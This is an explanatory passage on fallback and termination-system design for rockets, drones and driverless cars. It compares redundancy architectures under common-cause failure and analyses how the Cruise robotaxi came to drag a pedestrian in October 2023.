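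An appendix to Part 417 also required the termination system to work independently of every other system on the rocket. As under the European drone rules, the operator had to justify each shared component, in this case by demonstrating that sharing it would not reduce the termination system's reliability. The appendix allowed connections for arming the system, sending data to the ground and shutting down the engines.

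In the traditional arrangement, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket by radar and telemetry and sends a coded radio command if the rocket crosses a safety limit. Receivers on board then cut the engines or fire explosive charges. The officer's equipment is part of the stop path, and the Code of Federal Regulations applies the 0.999 target to it separately, including its power supply and air conditioning. If the ground and onboard parts each just meet the target and fail independently, the whole chain works 99.8 per cent of the time, not counting human mistakes.

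Many operators have since moved the decision onto the rocket. SpaceX began using an autonomous system as the main flight termination system on its Falcon 9 in February 2017. Before launch, engineers load the limits of the permitted flight path into the onboard unit, which checks the rocket's position and speed against them and triggers termination if the rocket exceeds them. The unit needs no command link, radar or officer, so a failure on the ground can't stop it.

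The termination unit must not rely on the guidance system for the rocket's position. NASA developed its version as a self-contained subsystem, with its own processors and redundant satellite navigation and inertial sensors. It can therefore detect a deviation even when the guidance computer calculates that the rocket is on course. On Ariane 5, a termination unit that relied on the navigation data could have acted on the same bad data as the main computer.

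Autonomy replaces a human judgement with software and a file of limits. If two redundant units run the same program with the same file, a mistake in the program or the file can defeat both units. In *Computing System Safety* (2021), the FAA tells applicants to identify all safety-related software and computing hardware, and to set requirements for each item according to how critical it is. The 2025 draft doesn't cover the software in an automated termination unit. According to the FAA, highly reliable systems typically follow a separate standard from the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges.

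### Starship's late break-up in April 2023

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster for the first time, from Texas. By SpaceX's account, leaking propellant caused fires at the base of the booster, which cut the connection to the primary flight computer. The rocket lost control of most of its engines, lost height and began to tumble. The autonomous termination system issued the destruct command, and all the detonators fired as expected.

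The rocket did not break up immediately, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. Starship broke up over the Gulf of Mexico about 237 seconds after engine ignition. SpaceX then strengthened the system and requalified it before the next flight.

The separation from the flight computer seems to have worked, because the termination system detected the problem and acted after the primary system had lost control. The weakness was in the charges' effect on the rocket's structure. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the detonators fired. At 300 metres per second, a vehicle covers 12 km in 40 seconds, so after a delay like this, debris can land well beyond the area that planners expected.

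### Why a crude fallback is easier to keep separate

The surveyor's cut-off doesn't have to recognise obstacles, plan a path or keep the drone level, so it doesn't need to share the autopilot's sensors or code. The company does most of the difficult work before take-off, including deciding where the drone may fall. Once the drone is on the ground with its motors off, it usually stays safe.

Ending a flight this way requires extra land as a buffer. EASA's simple method for sizing the buffer allows three seconds for the pilot and equipment to react. A multirotor at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. If it then falls from 100 metres, ignoring air resistance and wind, it travels another 90 metres horizontally, so the buffer must be about 150 metres wide. A square operational volume 1 km on each side would need roughly another two-thirds of a square kilometre around it. A parachute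 makes the impact gentler but can make the buffer wider. With an 8 metre per second wind and a descent rate of 5 metres per second, the same drone would need a buffer about 236 metres wide.

A driverless car has no such buffer, because other people are using the road around it before and after it stops. An independent device that only applied the brakes would be fairly easy to build, but Brettin and colleagues showed that straight-line braking can be unsafe when another vehicle is following. A safer fallback has to steer and detect what is around it, and each added ability gives designers a reason to reuse the primary system's sensors, maps or software.

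False alarms also matter more on the road. If a drone's cut-off triggers by mistake over an empty field, the operator loses the drone. CEN's draft leaves unwanted activations out of its definition of reliability for termination systems. A car that brakes hard for no reason in fast traffic could cause a crash, so its fallback must reliably act only when needed, which again requires better information.

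Whether a crude, separate stop is suitable depends more on the surroundings than on the type of machine. A driverless lorry in a closed mine could use a crude, separate brake if the operator kept everyone else off the haul road. A drone carrying a passenger could not use a simple power cut-off, even over empty ground. SORA does not cover carrying people, and EU rules require certification for drones designed to do so.

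## Four designs for a driverless highway car, compared under common-cause failure

On a highway, a driverless car's fallback has to steer, brake and track other vehicles until the car stops, so it is itself a small driving system. Engineers have to decide how much of the primary system it may reuse. Many of their designs derive from an idea that the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for machines whose main control software is too complex to verify fully.

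### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, a simple controller and a switch. The complex controller normally runs the machine. The simple one performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. The switch hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

*Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021) explains that Simplex originally let engineers upgrade control software while a machine was running, with the simple controller filling in during the change. When safety depends on this arrangement, the simple controller and the switch need hardware separate from that of the complex software, because a crash or an overload in that software can otherwise stop all three.

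For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, the latest safe moment to switch follows from the stopping distance. If the simple controller needs t seconds to start braking and then slows the car at a rate a from speed v, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 100 km/h, with t = 0.5 s and a = 4 m/s², d is about 110 metres. A switch that acts when the obstacle is 100 metres away acts too late, even if the simple controller then works perfectly. The switch also needs a correct distance. If it relies on the complex controller's sensor, and that sensor reads 150 metres when the true distance is 100, the switch won't act.

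Simplex requires engineers to work out the safe limits in advance. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) relax that requirement because nobody can list every situation on a public road. Their "safety supervisor" also estimates the current risk while the car is driving. They reject running two copies of the main driving software, which may keep the car going after a hardware fault but leaves the software as hard to verify as before.

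In a doer/checker/fallback design, the doer drives, the checker tests whether the doer's planned path is safe, and the fallback stops the car if the checker rejects the path. The doer corresponds to Sha's complex controller, the checker to the rule that operates the switch, and the fallback to the simple controller.

### What the fallback needs of its own

A fallback that can stop a car safely needs everything on the stop path, but it doesn't need a private copy of every part.

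| Need | Purpose during the stop | What the fallback can reasonably share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Finding the lane edges and nearby vehicles | The primary system's sensor data as extra information, but not as its only source |
| Localisation | Knowing where the car is and whether there is a shoulder | A recent position, which it can update for a few seconds from the car's own movement |
| Planning | Choosing a path and a braking rate | A recent emergency path, if the fallback can check it |
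| Computer | Running the software | Very little, because a failed processor or operating system stops every program on it |
| Power | Keeping everything running until the car stops | The main supply, if a separate reserve can take over |
| Brakes and steering | Carrying out the stop | Wheels, tyres and steering rack, but not the only motor or its only controller |

Törngren and colleagues want the supervisor to have its own sensors, perhaps developed from those that today's cars use for active safety. These sensors only have to support a short manoeuvre, but they must be highly reliable. The supervisor keeps a simplified model of its surroundings and plans continuously, so it is ready to take over. It also receives the main system's sensor status, list of nearby objects and intended path.

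Both systems use the same steering, brakes and power supply. Törngren and colleagues assume that the vehicle can tolerate most faults in these parts by itself, though not a flat tyre. For most kinds of fault, they specify which system should detect it during driving. They assign neither system to detect common-cause faults, and rely on good design practice to prevent them.

### Four ways to arrange the parts

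*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a Level 4 highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways and has to stop safely without human help. The Safety & Architecture working group of a body called The Autonomous had selected the designs as representative. Two of the study's five authors work for TTTech Auto, which supplies the car industry.

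All four designs share a last resort, a minimal risk manoeuvre stored in advance, such as steady braking to a stop. The car carries it out when no part of the system can produce a command that the others accept.

**Triple modular redundancy (TMR)** uses three complete driving systems, each running different software to process sensor data, plan a path and calculate commands. Two identical voters compare the commands and accept any that two systems roughly agree on. If all three disagree, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre. If two systems have stopped sending commands, the voters accept the third system's commands, even if they are wrong.

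**The channel-wise design**, which Kopetz proposed in 2022, has a main driving system, a fallback that constantly plans a stop, and a checker with its own model of the surroundings. The checker checks the paths planned by both systems. It also confirms that the two units that select the commands received the same data the driving systems sent. If the fallback fails, the main system stops the car.

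**The layer-wise design**, from a patent by Wagner, Koopman and colleagues, gives the main driving system and the fallback a checker each. If the checker for the main system rejects its path or goes silent, the fallback layer stops the car. If the fallback layer fails first, the main layer keeps driving.

**AD-EYE**, from Mohan and Törngren, puts the main driving system in one channel and splits a second channel in two. One half monitors the main system, using simplified perception to limit what it may do. The other half is the fallback, which stops the car along a path that engineers validated beforehand, but nothing monitors that path.

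The designs differ most in how they respond when one part goes silent:

| Design | Main driving system | Its checker | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | The other two systems continue | No separate checker | No separate fallback |
| Channel-wise | The fallback stops the car | The car uses the stored manoeuvre | The main system stops the car |
| Layer-wise | The fallback stops the car | The fallback stops the car | The car drives on |
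| AD-EYE | The fallback stops the car | The car uses the stored manoeuvre | The main system stops the car |

### How the model represents failure

The study uses stochastic activity networks, which extend a type of diagram called a Petri net. Each part starts with a token in its "working" place. After a random time the part fails, and its token moves to a place for silent failures or to one for erratic failures. A part that fails erratically keeps sending wrong output. Rules use the positions of all the tokens to determine whether the car is still driving, has stopped safely or has reached an unsafe state. The software calculates the probability of each outcome over time without simulating individual trips.

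Failures occur at a constant rate, so a part with failure rate λ still works after t hours with probability e^(−λt). Drago and colleagues define safety at time t as the probability that the car has not reached the unsafe state, and reliability as the probability that it is still driving. A safe stop therefore reduces reliability but not safety.

The inputs are few:

| Input | Baseline | Range tested |
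|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a complex part, such as a driving system or checker | 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fixed in the reported comparison |
| Failure rate of a simple part, such as a voter or selector | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Fixed in the reported comparison |
| Share of complex-part failures with a common cause | 12.5% | 5–20% |
| Share of failed complex parts that send wrong output | 30% | 10–50% |
| Chance that the stored manoeuvre ends safely | 85% | 75–95% |
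| Disagreement between healthy TMR systems | Three values compared | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour |

A common-cause event disables two or more complex parts together. The model exempts simple parts from such events because it assumes engineers can isolate and verify them. It also assumes that simple parts fail only by going silent.

### Which design does best

None of the four designs was best on every measure. The study followed them for up to 35,000 hours, then calculated how each would finally stop if it ran without repair.

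| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Reliability | Chance that the final stop is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest, but declining | Below the two better TMR versions | Similar to TMR with low disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second overall, and steady | Below AD-EYE | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Intermediate | Intermediate | Highest |
| TMR, low disagreement | Falls behind channel-wise over time | Among the highest | Lower than with high disagreement |
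| TMR, medium disagreement | Below AD-EYE | Among the highest | Lower than with high disagreement |
| TMR, high disagreement | Lowest | Lowest | Highest of the TMR versions |

The layer-wise design and TMR keep driving after some failures, which makes them reliable but gives a second failure time to occur. The channel-wise design stops after almost any failure. This interrupts more trips but limits how long the car drives with a fault.

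The last column is less useful for a maintained car. At two hours of driving a day, 35,000 hours is about 48 years, and an owner would normally repair a known fault long before a second one appeared. But an owner won't know to repair a hidden fault, and AD-EYE's fallback can develop one that nothing detects until the car needs the fallback.

As erratic failures became more common, the layer-wise design and TMR ended unsafely more often. Results for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design changed little, because both try to stop after the first failure, whatever its form. These two designs were more sensitive than the other two to the success rate of the stored manoeuvre, which they use more often.

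### Why common causes appear to matter so little

Drago and colleagues varied the share of common-cause failures but never ran the model without them. Their settings table gives 20 per cent as the highest share, although the discussion of the results gives 15. Most of the designs ran longer on average before they stopped operating when the share was higher. The order of the designs on that measure stayed the same, and the balance between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed.

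It would be a mistake to conclude that sharing is harmless. The longer operating times come from how the model counts failures. Each complex part's total failure rate is fixed, so one event that disables two or three parts replaces several separate failures. With three complex parts and a common-cause share s, failure events occur at a rate of roughly

3λ(1 − s) + λs = λ(3 − 2s).

The next table applies this approximation to λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. It includes a case without common-cause failures, which is outside the range the study tested.

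| Common-cause share | Average time to the first failure event | Share of events that disable several parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33,300 hours | 0% |
| 5% | 34,500 hours | 1.7% |
| 12.5% | 36,400 hours | 4.5% |
| 20% | 38,500 hours | 7.7% |

With more sharing, the first failure comes later, but it is more likely to take the fallback with it.

The stable balance between safe and unsafe endings depends on the stored manoeuvre. In the channel-wise design, the car already needs this manoeuvre when the checker alone goes silent. With the baseline values, that happens about 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour (10⁻⁵ × 0.875 × 0.7). The manoeuvre fails 15 per cent of the time, which gives about 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe endings per hour. Common-cause events occur about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and if every one of them leads to the stored manoeuvre, they add only 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe endings per hour. Changing the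 common-cause share therefore has little effect, because single checker failures lead to the manoeuvre about five times as often as common-cause events do. This rough calculation ignores wrong commands that a faulty checker accepts.

In the model, the stored manoeuvre has the same 85 per cent chance of success after a shared failure as after a single one. If the shared cause also disabled the manoeuvre, for example by cutting power to the brakes, common causes would produce 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ unsafe endings per hour and become the larger source of them. The results therefore apply only to a car whose stored manoeuvre remains separate from everything else.

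### Which conclusions rest on assumptions

Drago and colleagues used preliminary estimates agreed with the working group as input values. They did not check the results against real vehicles, and they present the differences as indicative.

Two of the study's simplifications leave out benefits that the designs are meant to provide. Every complex part has the same failure rate, so AD-EYE's simplified fallback fails as often as the main driving system, although Sha's argument for a simple controller is that it should fail less often. The common-cause share is also the same for every design, so TMR gains nothing from using three different programs. The study lacked reliable data for setting different values, and arbitrary ones could have biased the comparison. But with these simplifications, it can't show how much simplicity or dissimilar software helps.

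Some conclusions follow from the structure of the designs and would hold with different numbers. A design that stops after any fault will interrupt more trips than one that continues. A design that votes among different programs needs a way to handle disagreements that arise when no program is faulty. The ranking of the designs is less certain, especially if a real fallback fails much less often than the system it replaces.

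At the assumed rates, a strict target would also allow very little sharing. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* suggests that a Level 4 system should fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours. If the primary system fails once in 10⁵ hours, the formula from the first section gives a maximum beta factor of 0.001, even if the fallback never fails on its own. The lowest common-cause share in the study was 5 per cent, or 50 times that limit. A stored manoeuvre that works 85 per cent of the time would help, but the system would still miss the target.

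### A second computer and second software

Manufacturers can add a computer without adding different software, or run different software on one computer. The two measures protect against different faults.

| | Same software | Different software |
|---|---|---|
| **One computer** | A restart may clear a temporary fault, but the car has no control during it | One program may survive a bug in the other, but not a failed processor or operating system |
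| **Two computers** | The second can survive a broken processor and some timing faults, but usually not a bug that the same input triggers in both | The second can survive either kind of fault, unless both systems share the bad input or specification |

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar distinction. They use "redundant" for spare modules that do the same job in an equivalent way, and "diversity" for different sensors, algorithms and models. Their work mainly concerns attacks. If somebody alters the main copy of a program, a verified spare copy is a good replacement, but a poor one if the attacker can exploit the same weakness in both.

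Schorn describes a design that pairs an Infineon safety controller with two ARM-based microcontrollers. Using different chips reduces the risk that one flaw in a chip affects both channels, but if engineers compiled the same planning program for both channels, a mistake in its logic would still affect both.

Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so failures may not be independent even for the design in the lower right-hand cell of the table. A fallback with a simpler task has a better chance of avoiding the primary system's mistakes because it doesn't have to overtake, merge or predict what a cyclist will do in ten seconds.

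### What manufacturers have published

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed and obtained approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper simplifies its examples, so the numbers illustrate the method, not the car's performance.

In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. The sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. In 1,000 encounters they miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited sample, the framework estimates their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that two or more sensors miss the same person is

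p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. Measuring the sensors separately requires about one hundredth as much data.

That whole saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The probability of missing a pedestrian rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the original figure, yet a test with 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, on the grounds that the three sensors work on different physical principles. Their framework includes a separate step for analysing dependent performance, where problems like spray should be examined.

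For software bugs, BMW's framework relies on the development and testing methods of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, because engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. The framework can estimate how often sensors miss something, but it does not provide a beta factor for two computers that run the same program.

BMW also limits what the fallback has to do. In the framework's example of a traffic-jam system, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond in time, or an abnormal condition prevents the system from continuing safely, the car stops in its lane. Braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres, compared with seven seconds and nearly 100 metres from 100 km/h. Other vehicles in a traffic jam are also moving slowly, so stopping in the lane is much easier to justify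 than on a fast, open motorway.

A driverless taxi can't ask a driver to take over. Törngren and colleagues examined safety reports that Waymo and General Motors had released by 2018. Both companies said they duplicated all critical subsystems and used different methods for collision avoidance and perception, with sensors whose fields of view overlap. But the reports gave little detail about how the cars handled different types of fault, or what happened when duplicated channels disagreed.

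Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024* notes that manufacturers' hardware and software designs are proprietary and hard to compare. A statement that a car has a backup computer is good evidence that the car is protected against a broken processor. To judge how well the car is protected against a software fault, outsiders would also need to know which code, trained models, maps and sensor data the two computers share.

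### Cost, weight and power

Extra computers, sensors and cables cost money, add weight and use electricity. Schorn reports that designers consider aircraft-style triple redundancy less suitable for cars, mainly for economic reasons. A car can also usually reach a safe state sooner than an aircraft, so it needs its fallback for a much shorter time. Designers have therefore proposed a smaller "limp-home" system that does only enough to bring the car to a stop.

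In one such design, a safety processor checks the results of two powerful processors and forwards them to the steering and brakes. A smaller fallback computer continuously sends its own commands. The steering and brakes follow the main computer's commands and switch to the fallback's if those stop arriving. This design is cheaper than three full driving computers and handles a silent failure well. But if the safety processor fails to detect a wrong command, the steering and brakes will follow it.

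Cost is a good reason to make the fallback small, but a weaker reason for it to share the main system's software and sensor data. A limp-home computer can be small because its task is small. It still needs enough separate information to do that task after the main system has failed.

### A fallback that seldom takes over

Shared software has another apparent advantage. The main driving program runs every day, so engineers quickly find many of its faults. If a separate program takes control only once in several years, its faults may stay hidden.

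The fallback can stay active, however. In the channel-wise design, it plans a stop continuously, and the checker evaluates every plan. Engineers can also test the fallback's computer, sensors and power supply each time the car starts. If hidden faults appear at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours finds them all, the average probability that the fallback is broken when needed is about λT/2. For λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, that is 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a test every ten hours and 5 × 10⁻³ with a test every 1,000 hours.

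Schorn points out that a backup that runs constantly wears out and uses more energy, while one that is switched off takes time to start. One compromise is to keep the second computer on standby and regularly send it a copy of the main computer's state and input data. The second computer can then take over quickly, but the copy may contain the error that caused the switch. The second computer should therefore check the copied data against its own sensor readings before using it.

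Daily use of the main software shows that it handles ordinary traffic, but is also weaker evidence that the same software will work as a fallback. The fallback has to work in situations where the main software has just failed.

### When the channels disagree

The most persuasive reason not to use several different programs is that they can disagree even when none has failed. Two sound driving systems may choose different paths around the same obstacle, and a voter may have no way to detect that both are safe. At the study's highest disagreement rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, this would happen about once a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours daily, or about three times as often as all failures of the three TMR systems combined. Each disagreement triggers the stored manoeuvre, which has a 15 per cent chance of ending unsafely, and this is why TMR with high disagreement was the least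 safe design.

Identical programs would agree more often, but they would also make the same mistakes. A checker is a better compromise because it only tests whether a path is acceptable, so it can accept either route around the obstacle.

A checker can still reject a safe path. Törngren and colleagues warn that simpler and more cautious perception may catch some mistakes but also create new hazards through false alarms. Developers therefore have to measure how often the checker accepts dangerous paths and how often it rejects safe ones. Tuning it to reduce one kind of error often increases the other.

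### Fitting redundancy to the operating domain

A car that drives only in some conditions may not need every backup. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) proposes a method for finding parts that a manufacturer could remove, move or combine. The method starts from the conditions in which the car drives, the faults it must tolerate and the task it must still perform after each fault. A cheaper design is eligible only if it passes all the safety checks.

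The method was applied to an invented car with 18 parts, including eight sensors, two computers, two network paths and two power supplies. At first, the car had to keep driving in a reduced mode after most faults. It failed the checks in six cases, the worst of which was judging the speed of vehicles ahead in fog after a radar failure. It passed when it was allowed to stop, rather than keep driving, after camera, lidar and radar failures. When this change applied to all five types of sensor fault, the number of additional coverage failures caused by removing a sensor fell from 292 to 73.

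Even then, the rear camera was the only part the method could simply remove. It could not remove either computer, or any two parts together. Combining sensors worked better. The largest saving, 5.55 per cent of the modelled lifetime cost, came from transferring part of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar.

The principle is sound, and BMW's traffic-jam system shows how a narrow operating domain can make the fallback's job easier. The numerical case for sharing is much weaker. Ferreira and Fallahi chose all the inputs for demonstration and left out the cost of towing stopped cars and losing their use. Their rule for combining sensors also leaves correlated failures for separate analysis. Combining two sensors may save a little money but create a common cause of failure that the calculation omits. A manufacturer should add common-cause failures to the model before removing the spare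 sensor.

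## Cruise, October 2023: a pull-over manoeuvre chosen from a wrong picture of the crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi braked to a stop, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Its computers, brakes and steering all worked, and its designers had intended pulling over as a safe response to a collision. But the software chose that manoeuvre using the same object tracking that had just lost the woman.

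Cruise (2024) published two investigations it commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis omits many technical passages. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from both investigations and drew safety lessons that were outside the firms' remit.

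### The collision, second by second

At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, the woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h and speeding up. |
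| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi has reached 22 km/h. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses its steady track of her and afterwards recognises her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h. Its software records a side impact. |
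| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h. |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | The software registers abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres, with a rear tyre on her legs. |

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking at −0.78 seconds would have prevented contact, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before that. Its judgement that a human driver probably could not have avoided her is better supported. Exponent adds that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

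Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. The software predicted she would be clear in time, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

### How the software chose to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software could either keep the car where it had stopped or move it out of traffic. A collision detection subsystem made that choice based on the type of object, the point of impact and the likely severity.

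According to Exponent, the subsystem worked out the point of impact from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. By then the lidar sensors had a clear view of only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one. It therefore triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

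The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so this order should have left it where it was. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If the software had avoided either error, the car would probably have stayed still. But a correct map would have helped only because of the lane the car happened to be in. In any other lane, the side-impact error alone could have set the car moving.

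The software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. The subsystem treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person, so it did register that the car might have hit somebody. Cruise had designed its rules to let the car move after a side impact even when a person might have been hit.

### Working equipment and a wrong choice

Most of the stop path worked. The car detected the collision and stopped within 1.8 seconds, braking at an average of about 4.3 m/s². It then accelerated and steered as commanded. The failures were in choosing how to stop and in keeping the woman safe after the first stop.

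Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Yet Cruise had already told the federal road safety regulator, in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), that all 950 copies of its driverless software had a defect. Both statements can be true, because the software ran as its developers had written it but was unsafe in this situation. This was a systematic fault, in the sense used in the first section.

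A fairly crude check of wheel speeds limited the harm. The pull-over could have continued for up to 30 metres, but it ended after 6 because the sensors showed the left rear wheel turning differently from the others. The check didn't use the lidar, the cameras or the map, so the mistaken picture of the crash could not affect it. But it was not designed to detect a trapped person. Cruise graded such faults by how well the car could still drive, and Koopman points out that the grade for this fault called for a gradual stop. The car took another three seconds to come to rest.

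Cruise told a California regulator that the car had pulled out of its lane to reach a minimal risk condition. The car's final position fits SAE International's definition of that term, but it wasn't a safe state because the car was resting on a woman's legs.

### What would have kept the car still

A second computer running the same software on the same sensor data and map would have ordered the same manoeuvre. Different software might have done better, but the lidar data showed little more than a raised leg. A separate checker, as in some of the highway designs in the previous section, would have helped only if it could detect somebody under the car or rejected movement after a collision.

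A contact sensor across the front bumper could have corrected the side-impact error, and a sensor under the floor could have detected the woman before the car moved off. Neither would have depended on tracking her before the crash.

The car had other evidence, though. Its anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Koopman, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that recognising them would have prevented the dragging without a new sensor. That is true of this crash, but another victim might lie entirely under the floor, and a model's training data may include very few images of legs sticking out from under a car. A dedicated sensor would be more dependable. Its false alarms would do little harm if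 they could only keep a car stopped after it had registered a collision.

Cruise could also have prevented the dragging with a rule that the car stay stopped after any collision. That rule depends only on detecting a collision, which the software did correctly. It would also have been enough here for the car to stay stopped after hitting anything that might be a person, wherever on the car the impact was. This narrower rule would let the car clear the road after a scrape with another car, but it might not protect a motorcyclist who fell under the robotaxi if the software recorded only a collision with a vehicle.

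The remaining option was a check by Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona. They had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One operator saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. The car had requested guidance but moved without waiting for an answer, so even a short wait would have given the staff a chance to keep it still.

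People can misjudge a crash too. Cruise first logged this one as minor, based on information from the remote centre, and took two hours to upgrade it. A remote check also needs a working connection and somebody free to answer. If the car has hit something that may be a pedestrian and no answer comes, it should stay where it is by default.

### Testing the recall remedy

Cruise responded by updating the collision detection subsystem, and says that with the update, the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The update would not have changed anything before 1.78 seconds in the timeline above. The robotaxi would not have dragged the woman, but it would still have hit her at 30 km/h and run over her, and rescuers would still have had to free her.

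The company did not explain in the filing how the updated software chooses a manoeuvre. If the update only improves the distinction between front and side impacts, an unusual body position could still cause a wrong classification. If it keeps the car still after contact with anything that might be a person, the point of impact no longer matters. Either version could pass a replay of the October crash, so it is a weak test. A better test would vary the woman's position, the sensor data and the map errors, and count how often the car moved off with somebody underneath.

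Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have one such collision about every three and a half months at the higher rate and about every three years at the lower rate. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5 and 39 per cent, so we cannot tell from one crash where in the range the true rate lies.

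Zoox, another robotaxi company, later had a related problem. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* describes a collision in San Francisco in May 2025, after which an e-scooter rider fell. The robotaxi kept moving until it had completed its turn, but did not touch the rider after the fall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the federal regulator, explains that a stationary or very slow Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying beside it and move off.

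The filing also mentions a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts Zoox's remote staff. The alert doesn't depend on tracking the person, but it protects somebody under the car only if the car waits for a reply.

### The case for pulling over

Staying in a live lane can also be deadly, because another driver may hit the stopped car and endanger its passengers, anyone lying injured nearby and people who have come to help. The stopped car can also delay an ambulance on its way to someone else. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles began almost as soon as the service opened in summer 2022, and that people also complained that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly, although the public part of the investigation does not confirm it.

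A simple comparison shows when a car should wait. Let p be the probability that somebody is trapped under or against the car after a collision, and r the probability per minute that another vehicle hits it while it stands in the lane. If moving with a person trapped would do about as much harm as a second crash, waiting t minutes for a reliable check is safer when

p > rt.

If r is 1 in 1,000 per minute and a remote check takes half a minute, the car should wait whenever p is above 1 in 2,000. These values are illustrative, but p is surely much higher than 1 in 2,000 after a robotaxi hits an unidentified object in a city crosswalk. If a lorry clips the car's mirror on a dark motorway, p is close to zero and r may be far higher, so the car should probably pull over at once.

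No fixed rule gives the right answer in both situations. A car needs information about the collision to tell them apart, and that information is least reliable just after an impact. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, is unambiguous. This is a good default on city streets, where traffic is slow and a remote operator can answer quickly, but on a motorway it could leave the car in danger for too long. Waiting also does more harm when many cars stop at once, as the next section describes.

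### What followed for Cruise

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but they did not mention it. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, citing the failure to disclose the pull-over. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and issued the recall.

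Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The woman survived, and Koopman cites reports of a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. NBC Miami reports that Cruise later left the robotaxi business.

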